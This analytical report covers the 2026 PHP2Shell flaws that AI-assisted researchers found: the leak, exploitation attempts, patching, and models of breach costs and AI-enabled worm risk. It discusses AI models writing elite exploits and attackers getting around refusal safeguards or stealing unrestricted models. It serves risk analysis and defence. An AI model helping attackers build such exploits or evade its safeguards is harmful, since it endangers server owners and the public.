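PHP's bug list had contained the main clue for six years. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* begins earlier, in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP through its memory limit. He thought the flaw was so serious that he never published his exploit. In 2020, someone reported that PHP left temporary files behind when it ran out of memory, which seemed harmless. Auditors found the same problem in 2024, but it stayed unfixed because they did not prove that an attacker could use it.

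Calif, whose researchers had also made the WeChat worm, started examining PHP on 30 July 2026 at OpenAI's invitation. The team did not expect to find anything critical, because other researchers had already examined PHP extensively with AI models. But it asked questions based on Esser's old attack, and by 1 August it had found the first flaw, which gave it a way into WordPress. It later found two better variants, which worked reliably against the two usual ways of running PHP on a server.

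Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. This was not an exceptionally strong model by October's standards, and it failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy test. Earlier AI-assisted audits had missed the flaw, so the researchers' knowledge of a 22-year-old attack may have mattered as much as the model. Attackers without that knowledge might have missed the flaw too. But Calif has now published its story, and anyone can ask a model the same kind of question about other programs.

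The cloud security firm Wiz found both flaws independently, which is more worrying because if two friendly teams could find them before the patches came out, a hostile team could have too. Wiz's researchers said that the newest models made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, this took two weeks.

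### The leak and the patches

OpenAI, PHP's developers, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared a response in secret for about two months, but the secrecy failed a few days too early. On 17 October, one of Amazon's *honeypots*, decoy machines set up to attract attackers, recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. The attempt came from a service that hides its users' addresses. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. OffSeq says that information about the flaws leaked, but the attacker might have found them independently.

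The timeline uses UTC. Its counts of attempts come from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as quoted in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Calif finds the first flaw |
| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot records the first known attempt |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's honeypots receive their first suspicious request |
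| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon sees more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches; Cloudflare has seen thousands of attempts in the previous 10 hours |
| 21 October, about 14:45 | Cloudflare's count reaches tens of thousands |
| 21 October, about 16:00 | Cloudflare's count reaches hundreds of thousands |
| 22 October | Cloudflare's count reaches millions |
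| 26 October | CISA confirms that attackers are exploiting the flaws |
| 29 October | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to act |

The patches came 81 days after Calif's first discovery, within the customary 90 days. If the attacker of 17 October had a working exploit, every organisation's exposure window opened four days before a patch was available.

The attempts on PHP2Shell that Cloudflare counted probably multiplied because more people had heard of it, and one person with a script can send a great many requests. The growth curve looks like a worm's, but the cause was different from that of Code Red, whose attacks multiplied because every infected machine attacked others. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that honeypots and other sensors run by a threat intelligence lab in Delft recorded more than 50,000 requests by the morning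 of 26 October. They came from a little over 600 addresses in 70 countries, or about 80 requests per address. Only 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing to send code for the victim's machine to run.

### Websites go offline

On 21 October, the visible damage came from owners taking their own services offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) says that these owners included government agencies and media organisations, and that the downtime does not show that anyone hacked their sites. The Dutch cyber agency disconnected its own website. Japanese banks and airlines also took services offline, so the shutdowns extended well beyond the forums that had closed while they waited for the patch.

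The withdrawal was sudden and had a single cause, but it was far from society-wide. It was also fairly easy to bear because PHP's developers had announced when the patches would arrive, so an owner could close a site in the morning and expect to reopen it that evening. If attackers had been using the flaws and no patch was expected soon, the owner would have had to choose between closing the site indefinitely and running one that anyone might take over. Some administrators shared temporary settings that might reduce the risk, but Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, warned that only patching would fix the problem.

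On Monday 26 October, five days after the patches, CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with them (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). Two weeks later, it gave agencies about 20 days to deal with the Outlook flaw.

People nicknamed the month "Black October". The AI researcher Joshua Achiam compared the situation with March 2020, when COVID-19 closed schools and offices across much of the world, and Azhar's phrase "Wuhan moment" also alluded to the pandemic. The comparison fits the sudden closures better than the aftermath, because most sites could reopen as soon as their owners had patched them, while the pandemic closures of 2020 went on for months.

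On 26 October, the security firm Sophos published a post called "The Breachpocalypse is here". Despite the title, Sophos wrote that PHP2Shell had not yet become the mass exploitation event that much of the industry had braced for.

### What attackers broke into

Officials had been saying much the same since the day after the patches. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said the agency had seen attacks but no successful ones. He said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit", and that the BSI had planned for much faster attackers. Dutch and Japanese officials also knew of no successful attacks. These statements are good evidence that nothing spectacular happened in the first day, but weaker evidence that there were no quiet break-ins, which investigators often take weeks to discover.

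On 23 October, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the first report of a real victim, linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the claim two days later. Its researchers had seen an intruder at work in a vulnerable PHP application, but they could not confirm that the intruder had used these flaws to get in. The description attached to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) still says that attackers used PHP2Shell to reach password data at the agency.

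Honeypots gave clearer evidence that the flaws could be exploited. Most of these decoys, including OffSeq's, can't be exploited and only record what an attacker sends. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, instead set up real servers with unpatched PHP. Attackers ran code on them 35 times, and Karimi could match each request to the process it started. But he had deliberately made the attack easier by having a single PHP process handle all the requests. A busy website has many such processes, so his results show that attackers had a working method, but not that it would work on most sites.

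Some researchers already had better exploits. Calif had its own, and Matt Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, said his team had built one in less than a day. The most impressive report came from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose chief executive, Dan Guido, called its exploit "production-grade". According to Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security firm Suzu Labs, Guido said it worked on both common types of PHP server, with standard settings and heavy traffic, and gave full control of the machine. Outsiders can't check this because Trail of Bits has not released the exploit, but it is believable because Wiz said several partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

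The best evidence of real victims comes from the security firm Dream. On 25 October, its researchers found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers. Some of them belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit, for the core of the operating system, to gain rights that PHP2Shell alone did not give. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes what seems to be the same campaign, with targets in four countries, but counts 24 compromised firewalls rather than 25 servers. If most of the victims were firewalls, the headline figure of 70% of websites drew attention to the wrong machines.

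Dream's report and Unit 42's retraction can both be true, since they concern different victims. Dream also had more evidence than the presence of an intruder in a vulnerable program, because its researchers could describe how the attacker had combined the two exploits. The attribution to China is less certain than the break-ins, and Dream wrote only of what "appeared to be" a Chinese campaign. Even if other victims were still undiscovered, 25 servers is very few for flaws in software that most websites use.

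### Why mass compromise did not follow

The flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary websites. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist, explained PHP2Shell for the video channel Computerphile. Tsai quotes a viewer who summarised Bagley as saying that an attacker has to hit the same "slot" on the server repeatedly. This works on a test machine that nobody else is using, but on a real website, other visitors' requests keep changing the order in which the server uses its slots.

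Suppose that a server assigns each request to one of 20 slots at random and the attack needs five requests in the same slot. The chance that the other four land in the same slot as the first is 1 in 160,000. On a server with a single slot, they always do. If a better exploit needed only two requests in the same slot, the chance on the 20-slot server would be 1 in 20, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures are invented, but they show how most attackers could have failed to exploit PHP2Shell in October while someone with a better exploit could still use it. They may also help to explain why firewalls were among the victims, because a firewall's login page gets far fewer visitors than a popular website.

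Defenders also had an unusually good start. Cloudflare and others had protections ready when the patches came out. About six hours after the release, Stewart (2026) announced in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that every site on WordPress.com, a large hosting service, was already safe. DreamHost, another hosting company, had patched its entire network by the following day. Neither company's customers had to do anything. Because so much of the web depends on a few companies, they were able to repair a large part of it in hours, though the same concentration also lets one faulty update reach millions of machines.

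The outcome was partly luck. Anyone could read the 2020 bug report, and the first people known to have built an exploit from it chose to tell PHP's developers. Whoever attacked Amazon's honeypot on 17 October had at least four days before the patches, but either lacked a reliable exploit or did not use one widely enough for anyone to notice. Calif and Trail of Bits kept their working exploits private. Sanabria found that the publicly circulating ones did not work and concluded that "we lucked out", stressing "so far". He also cited research suggesting that public exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have.

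The difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered most in the first days. Few server owners could protect themselves before 21 October because they did not know about the flaws, yet the early attempts caused no known wave of break-ins. Defence probably became more important afterwards, since patched servers stayed safe even if attackers improved their exploits. On 26 October, Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at watchTowr, gave "a firm 'No'" when addressing whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening. He considered that the main question, and it is also what matters most for a collapse.

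That answer might have been different if attackers had had a better exploit. Calderone warned of "a much bigger mess" if someone adapted the Trail of Bits exploit to work against standard WordPress sites. The hosting companies' customers would have been largely safe within a day. Owners who ran their own servers would have been in much more danger, as would anyone whose site had not yet been patched when the attack began.

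### After October

Repairs continued long after news coverage had died down. Justin Timothy, of the security firm GuidePoint, expected large organisations to patch at once and small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they have little money for security. Some owners may also have wrongly thought they were safe, since updating WordPress, for example, does not update the PHP it runs on. An organisation that took 43 days to fix the flaws, the average reported by Verizon, would have finished on 3 December.

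*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP even before the emergency. PHP's developers released fixes for some versions they no longer normally support, back to 7.4, but the flaws go back to 5.4. Owners of installations older than 7.4 have to upgrade, which can break a site that relies on features PHP has since dropped.

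Other companies had to find out where they had used PHP in their own products. By 26 October, Cisco had identified four affected product lines, including equipment for video calls and wireless networks, and was still investigating others. Oracle's list of affected products included its Solaris operating system, backup software and several products for telephone companies. Each of these products needs its own update or workaround, so PHP's patch of 21 October did not by itself protect the people who use them.

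In a later summary of the threat, OffSeq says that millions of servers remained vulnerable and that attackers had compromised some Palo Alto Networks devices. The number of vulnerable servers is hard to measure from outside. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) explains that a server's version number can mislead in both directions. A fully patched Ubuntu machine may still report PHP 8.3.6, because Ubuntu adds the fix without changing the number. A scan that relied on version numbers would count it as vulnerable. Conversely, an owner may have installed the new version but forgotten to restart the server, which then keeps running the old code.

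More flaws turned up as researchers concentrated on PHP. *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that, two days after the emergency patches, PHP's developers warned of another way to run code on a server. It affected only sites with an unusual set-up, so the developers recommended turning off one feature and left the fix for a routine release. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a flaw that again let an attacker run code by interrupting PHP at the wrong moment, so even owners who had patched everything in October could not assume their sites were safe.

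John Gallagher, a vice-president at the security firm Viakoo, expected new cases to emerge for many months. A patch stops attackers from using the flaw again, but it does not remove a back door they have already installed. CISA said in October that it did not know whether any ransomware group had used PHP2Shell. A group that had used it could have kept its access and waited, and its victims might find out only when their files were locked.

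## How ordinary breaches differ from losses that strike everyone at once

A company that finds an intruder left over from PHP2Shell faces a large bill, but can usually pay it. The average data breach costs $4.99 million, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. That was 12% more than a year earlier, and the American average was $11.5 million, according to *Average cost of data breaches rose 12% this year* (2026) from the accountants' association WICPA.

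Attackers used AI in a quarter of the malicious breaches, mostly to impersonate people or build malware, and those breaches cost about $6 million on average. AI may not fully explain their higher cost, because the AI-enabled attacks fell most heavily on finance and energy, and breaches at financial firms cost $6.3 million on average.

A breach costs the company money first, but it also costs other people. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims, surveyed small business leaders and found that 38.3% had raised prices in 2025 to cover the cost of an incident, according to its podcast *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. Its *ITRC 2025 Annual Report Highlights Organization's Commitment* adds that 35% of identity-crime victims lost more than $10,000. The same research found that 11% lost more than $1 million, so the sample probably leans towards the worst cases.

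Such incidents are common. The centre counted 3,321 data compromises in the United States in 2025, a record, and another 1,803 in the first half of 2026, according to *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026). (A compromise can also be an accidental exposure, or a new leak of data that someone stole earlier.)

### The Binance theft

The largest single loss of 2026 was more than a thousand times the average. On 29 October, a thief took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance thought the thief had taken control of an engineer's laptop, used it to get into the company's systems, and submitted unauthorised withdrawals (Roberts, 2026, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*). The security firm TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. The FBI had blamed the same group for the previous record theft, $1.5 billion from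 the exchange Bybit in February 2025 (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*).

Binance froze customer withdrawals for about four weeks. When the freeze ended, the company said customers' assets were "fully backed and accounted for" (Cabral, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*, 2026). The rest of the market hardly moved. Bitcoin was down about 3% the next morning, and other markets were falling too. Roberts took this as a sign that traders expected Binance to absorb the loss.

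Rivals such as Coinbase also pledged support, and the issuers of two digital currencies tied to the dollar said they would freeze the stolen coins. The freeze may have come too late for some of the money, because the thief seems to have used stolen coins as security for a loan in another currency. These companies could help only because they had not been robbed that day too. If the same attack had hit the ten largest exchanges at once, each would have needed its cash and engineers for itself.

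### Why the damage stays limited

Most victims of a breach can rely on similar help. They can replace stolen cards and passwords, although names, addresses and social security numbers stay valid much longer. Customers can go to a competitor while a breached company repairs its systems. Insurers can pay even very large claims if few arrive together. The breaches at the hotel company Marriott and the bank Capital One probably used up insurance cover of $350 million and $400 million, according to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026).

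A shortage of help could add to the harm by making victims wait. As a rough example, suppose that American investigators and repair teams can take on 12 new cases a day. The 3,321 compromises of 2025 came to about nine a day, so in an ordinary year few victims would wait long. If all 3,321 cases began on the same day, the last victim would wait about nine months for help, and the average victim about four and a half.

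Waiting also makes each breach more expensive. If a breach costs $5 million with prompt help, the year's total is about $16.6 billion. If every week of waiting adds $500,000, the average cost rises to about $15 million and the total to about $49 billion, even though the same companies were breached. The capacity and the weekly cost are invented, but any estimate of a collapse that multiplies the number of victims by the cost of an ordinary breach will be too low because it leaves out the cost of waiting.

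### A few breaches hold most of the records

The sizes of breaches vary so much that an average can be misleading. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents, mostly American, between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 stolen records, the sizes followed a *power law*:

P(size ≥ *V*) = (*u* / *V*)^*b*

- *V* is a number of records.
- *u* is the size at which the pattern starts, about 70,000.
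- *b* is the tail exponent, which they estimated at 0.7, give or take 0.1. A smaller *b* means that huge breaches are less rare.

When *b* is 0.7, breaches ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so they account for about twice as many stolen records in total. The table applies the formula to 1,000 breaches of at least 100,000 records.

| Records in the breach | Expected number of breaches | Records in all of them |
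|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 800 | 230 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 160 | 460 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 32 | 920 million |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 6 | 1.8 billion |

The six breaches in the last row hold more records than the other 992 in the table, which would leave out one or two even larger ones. If the rows continued forever, the total would grow without limit, which is why statisticians say that a power law with *b* below 1 has an infinite mean. In reality, the number of people and accounts limits the total, but the average of any real list of breaches still depends mostly on the few largest.

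This pattern can make a stable danger look like a growing one. The longer people track breaches, the more likely they are to see a giant one. By Maillart and Sornette's formula, twice as many years of data would contain about 2.7 times as many stolen records, even if attackers became no more active or skilful.

### Whether breaches have been getting larger

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, thought this explained much of the alarm about breaches. They analysed 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no growth in size or frequency. In their simulations, the number of exposed records nearly quadrupled from one year to the next about one time in six, purely by chance. They preferred a log-normal curve, which has a finite mean, to Maillart and Sornette's power law. The upper ends of the two curves looked the same in the data, so the disagreement matters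 less than it seems.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, agreed that large breaches were not becoming noticeably more frequent but concluded that they were getting larger. They looked only at breaches of more than 50,000 records, in any country, from 2007 to 2015, which made up less than 10% of all breaches but more than 99% of the stolen records. The tail exponent, which measures how quickly breaches become rarer as their size increases, fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period. For sizes well below the maximum, this means a breach ten times as large went from being about 3.7 times as rare to only 2.3 times as rare.

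"The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy" estimated the maximum size of a breach at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half in five years. Before those five years were up, Yahoo disclosed in 2017 that data from three billion accounts had been stolen, ten times the projected limit. The paper had warned that a breach at an internet giant might break the pattern, but the error shows that a curve that fits past breaches can be a very poor predictor of the largest future one.

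Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, returned to the dispute with American data up to September 2017 and found that break-ins by outside hackers were becoming larger and more frequent. This may partly reconcile the two earlier studies, since Edwards and colleagues had grouped hackers with dishonest insiders and card fraud. In the new model's first test, its median forecast was that hackers would take 500 million records in the second half of 2018, which was close to the real total.

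The newest counts partly support both sides. DeXpose's *Data Breaches 2025* reports that the number of American compromises rose by 79% in the five years to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a stable frequency. The number of victims has no such trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline* reports that organisations sent 1.4 billion notices to victims in 2024 but only 279 million in 2025, because 2025 had no breaches on the scale of the Snowflake thefts. In the first half of 2026 there were 471 million notices. A single breach, at the education platform Canvas, accounted for 58% of them, although its 275 million victims may include many people outside the United States.

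### How linked losses change the total

Giant losses can come from one giant victim, like Yahoo or Binance, or from many ordinary victims at once. A collapse would be the second kind. Imagine 10,000 firms, each with a 2% chance per year of a $5 million loss. The expected total is 10,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $1 billion a year. As with the 1,000 hospitals that shared a program, linking the losses changes only the spread around that average. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

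σ = *L* × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*])

- σ is the standard deviation of the yearly total.
- *L* is the loss per firm, $5 million.
- *N* is the number of firms, 10,000.
- *p* is each firm's yearly chance of a loss, 0.02.
- *ρ* is the correlation between any two firms, which is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always suffer together.

If the losses are independent, the part in square brackets is 1 and the standard deviation is $70 million. Total losses are then between $800 million and $1.2 billion in nearly every year. If the correlation is just 0.05, the part in square brackets is about 501 and the standard deviation is about $1.6 billion.

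With a correlation of 0.05, if one firm has a loss, the chance that any other particular firm has one in the same year is 6.9% instead of 2%. This hardly matters for a single pair of firms, but it matters across 10,000 firms, which form about 50 million pairs.

The formula gives the size of the spread but not its shape. For example, the firms might share a supplier that fails badly once a century. In 99 years out of 100, about 170 firms have losses totaling about $840 million. In the other year, about 3,300 firms have losses totaling about $16.6 billion. This pattern has the same $1 billion average and the same correlation of 0.05. An insurer with $1.2 billion in reserve would look safe in most years, but in the bad year it would hold only about a fourteenth of what it owed. There is an 82% chance that 20 years of its records would include no bad year.

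Insurers normally protect themselves by adding customers, but this fails when losses are correlated. With a million independent firms instead of 10,000, the standard deviation of total losses would fall from 7% of the expected total to 0.7%. With a correlation of 0.05 between firms' losses, it would stay at about 157%.

Pooling can fail even when losses are uncorrelated if their distribution has a very heavy tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the tail exponent of cyber losses, measured in money, at 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.7, with no limit on losses, the average loss per firm in a pool of 100 would typically be about seven times a single firm's typical loss, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain an enormous loss. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), earlier research gave insurers no proven way to tell when such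 risks were worth pooling. Insurers can protect themselves by capping what they pay, but then the victims bear the rest.

Small cyber incidents that hit several organisations at once are already routine. The Identity Theft Resource Center counted 38 breaches at suppliers in the first half of 2026, which affected 206 organisations. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* found more than 150 events with several victims, along with four catastrophes, in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The paper assumes that small events and catastrophes follow the same pattern, so the many small events can help predict the rare catastrophes. Four catastrophes are too few to test this assumption, and the case of Yahoo gives reason to doubt it.

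### Whether small breaches do more harm in total

Edwards and colleagues suggested that it might make more sense to tackle the small breaches that are almost certain to happen than the rare ones that make headlines. The cost per record falls as breaches grow, which gives this view some support. Wheatley and colleagues used a cost of about $150 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records and $5 for larger ones. Criminals need a long time to exploit a huge number of stolen records, which gives banks and customers time to react.

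On that basis, they estimate that moderate breaches cost the United States $42 billion a year and large ones about $10 billion. The first figure is rough. They assume that 28% of firms with more than 100 employees have a moderate breach each year and lose 10,000 records on average, but those numbers work out to nearly $46 billion. Other methods give very different results. Edwards and colleagues expected American breaches to cost $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion over three years under one cost model, and $8.9 billion to $179 billion under another.

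Wheatley and colleagues thought breaches cost the world around $100 billion a year. A collapse that did $100 billion of damage, the benchmark in GovAI's study of the power grid, would have to happen every year to match that. A $1 trillion collapse would need a 10% chance per year, and a $10 trillion collapse would need a 1% chance. Unless a collapse is much more likely or costly than that, ordinary breaches probably do more harm on average.

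Even if ordinary breaches add up to larger losses, that isn't a reason to delay preventing a collapse. A company already has a reason to prevent its own breaches, since it pays for many of them. It has less reason to prevent linked losses, as the BIS staff members argued about flaws in shared software. Extra public effort may therefore achieve more against linked losses.

The two aims can also conflict. Wheatley and colleagues found in their earlier study that the frequency of breaches grows more slowly than company size, so a company 100 times as large has only about 16 times as many. Moving the data of 100 small firms to one large supplier might therefore prevent most of their breaches, but each remaining breach could expose all of them. In the example of 10,000 firms, suppose a move to shared suppliers halves each firm's yearly risk to 1% but raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.2. The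 expected loss falls from $1 billion to $500 million, but the standard deviation rises from about $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion, an increase that anyone judging the move by its average loss alone would miss.

### When most data has already leaked

Another argument for calm is that mass exposure would do little that ordinary breaches have not already done, because much of the data has already leaked. The Identity Theft Resource Center tells Americans to assume that criminals already have their data. If thieves hold 80% of a country's social security numbers, a leak of all of them would give them only the remaining 20%.

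In a survey of 1,040 people, 88% of those who had recently received a breach notice reported at least one bad consequence, such as more scam attempts or an attempted account takeover, according to a CNBC story reposted by Ubirata Online. But the consequences listed included spam and robocalls, which also reach people whose data has not leaked recently. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show how much of this trouble came from the latest leak.

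The argument works best for facts that rarely change, such as a name or a date of birth. It works less well for passwords, since a new leak contains the ones people use now. It hardly works for private messages or medical notes, which for most people have never leaked. An earlier leak of addresses would not have made the exposure of therapy notes any less harmful to the patients of Vastaamo, the Finnish psychotherapy company. Old leaks also don't reduce the harm when a hospital or a payment system stops working.

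## Estimates of likelihood and damage

Most published estimates try to measure the economic cost of outages in services such as hospitals and payment systems, and each covers only one or two of the ways a collapse could happen. The most detailed estimate comes from GovAI's study of AI-enabled worms, in which Halstead and Righetti asked how much more damage worms like WannaCry and NotPetya would do if AI let many more people write elite exploits.

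### GovAI's risk model

The model divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each class has a yearly chance *p* of releasing a worm that destroys or locks data on a large number of computers:

*p* = capability × willingness

The expected damage from the year's first major attack combines the five classes:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × *D*

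- Capability is the chance that a typical member of the class could build such a worm within a year. This takes an elite exploit and also the rest of the worm, such as the code that spreads it and locks the files.
- Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would release the worm if they could.
- The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks.
- *D* is the damage from one attack, which Halstead and Righetti put at no more than about $150 billion.

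The formula covers only the first attack because later ones are hard to predict. A major worm might frighten companies into improving their security or inspire imitators. The table gives the authors' middle estimates, before any further progress in AI.

| Attackers | Rough number | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest | At least one willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
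| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Experienced teams of 10 | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State-level teams of 100 | 10 to 50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| Leading states, teams of 1,000 | 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

These figures give about a 4% chance of a major worm in any year. Nearly all of that chance comes from states, which can build a worm but rarely want to release one. The hobbyists add little to the risk because they can't build one, though at least one of them would almost certainly release a worm if they had it.

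Halstead and Righetti then considered a scenario in which access to AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, the individual professionals in the table, write elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Raising the share from 0.1% to 25% increases their estimated chance of an attack by this class from 0.007% to 1.7%, and of any major worm from about 4% to about 6%.

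The increase is small because most of these hackers still can't do the other, easier parts of building a worm. If AI did those for them as well, the chance of any major worm would be about 25%, even without counting what the stronger groups would gain. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with these easier parts. Halstead and Righetti think a model that is good at exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, since both depend on general programming ability.

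Another weakness of the model, which the paper acknowledges, is that it has no separate figure for the number of attackers. A willingness close to 100% could mean a handful of willing hackers or thousands, and a group of thousands is much more likely to include someone with the skill.

### What the forecasters expected

GovAI also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December and January. They read a 16-page version of the study that left out the authors' estimates.

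The table shows the median answers about 2026. The 12% and 5% are worked back from the increases that the study reports.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, no further AI progress | 12% | 5% |
| The same, with the imagined advance | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
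| The same, with the imagined advance | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups roughly tripled their estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The superforecasters' initial estimate of 5% is close to the historical rate of about 6% a year, since only one worm, NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025.

The expected damage fits the historical record much less well. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused perhaps $11 billion to $14 billion of damage in those 17 years, or less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found their respondents' estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. They put more weight on their risk model, in which the advance adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

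Extreme outcomes may explain part of the gap. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without further progress in AI. That chance alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. It is also the closest the study comes to a probability of collapse, but nobody can check it, because almost every year would pass without such damage whether the chance was 0.1% or 0.01%.

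In addition, only six experts completed the whole first survey, so one person could move the median a long way. The organisers had picked experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other. The study recommends reading the results as orders of magnitude, which seems right for both the tripling and the dollar amounts.

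### From WannaCry to $100 billion

The damage estimates start from the cost of the 2017 worms. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and another $7.3 billion in losses at businesses that depended on them. With less confidence, Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion.

They then tried three ways of working out what the same worms could have done without their mistakes and limits:

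- WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours until a researcher triggered its off switch. At that pace, with no off switch and no patches, it would have infected 78 million computers after ten more hours and done $674 billion of damage.
- Ukraine's finance minister said NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its annual output. The same share of world output would be $408 billion.
- A Ukrainian official said NotPetya had destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The study gives $25 billion as the cost of replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each, but those numbers multiply to $50 billion.

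The two larger results are probably too high, because a worm slows down as it runs out of targets and owners start unplugging machines. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the other 90% adds less to the cost. The replacement figure is probably too low because it leaves out lost business.

Halstead and Righetti settled on around $100 billion in damage for 2017, partly because Lloyd's had estimated $85 billion to $193 billion for its ransomware scenarios. Windows has become harder to attack since then, so they treat about $150 billion as the most damage such a worm could do today.

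### Forecasts that Mythos overtook

The respondents expected the advance to take years. The study's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but its main text gives dates that are one year later for both groups. Both surveys ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

In an earlier test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for the same flaws 181 times. It also built an attack that took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. The attack met every condition for an elite exploit except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD.

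Halstead and Righetti now think the forecast dates look conservative. They did not think the advance had happened, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that such a version would be enough if anyone could download it.

In November, Moonshot AI released a model close to that, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at hacking simulated networks. But hacking simulated networks is not the same as writing an elite exploit. To find out whether the model lets moderately skilled hackers write one, someone would have to give it to a group of them for three months and count how many succeeded.

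2026 is almost over without a $10 billion worm, but this is weak evidence about the accuracy of the 41% and 15% forecasts, because they were for a year that starts after the advance has happened. A hacker who began three months of work with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release would not finish until February 2027.

### Safeguards and a head start

The survey also compared an unrestricted open release with two other policies. Under one, a company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and blocks attempts to get around the refusals. Under the other, four big software companies and three organisations of vetted bug-hunters get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else.

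The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since stronger groups might get around the safeguards, or steal the model and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the later open release would undo most of the benefit.

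The doubts about four months are reasonable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that users now install 90% of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. At that rate, four months would be enough to install most patches that developers had ready at the start, but developers would still need time to write the others. They expect AI checks on new programs to help only after 6 to 12 months, as new software replaces old.

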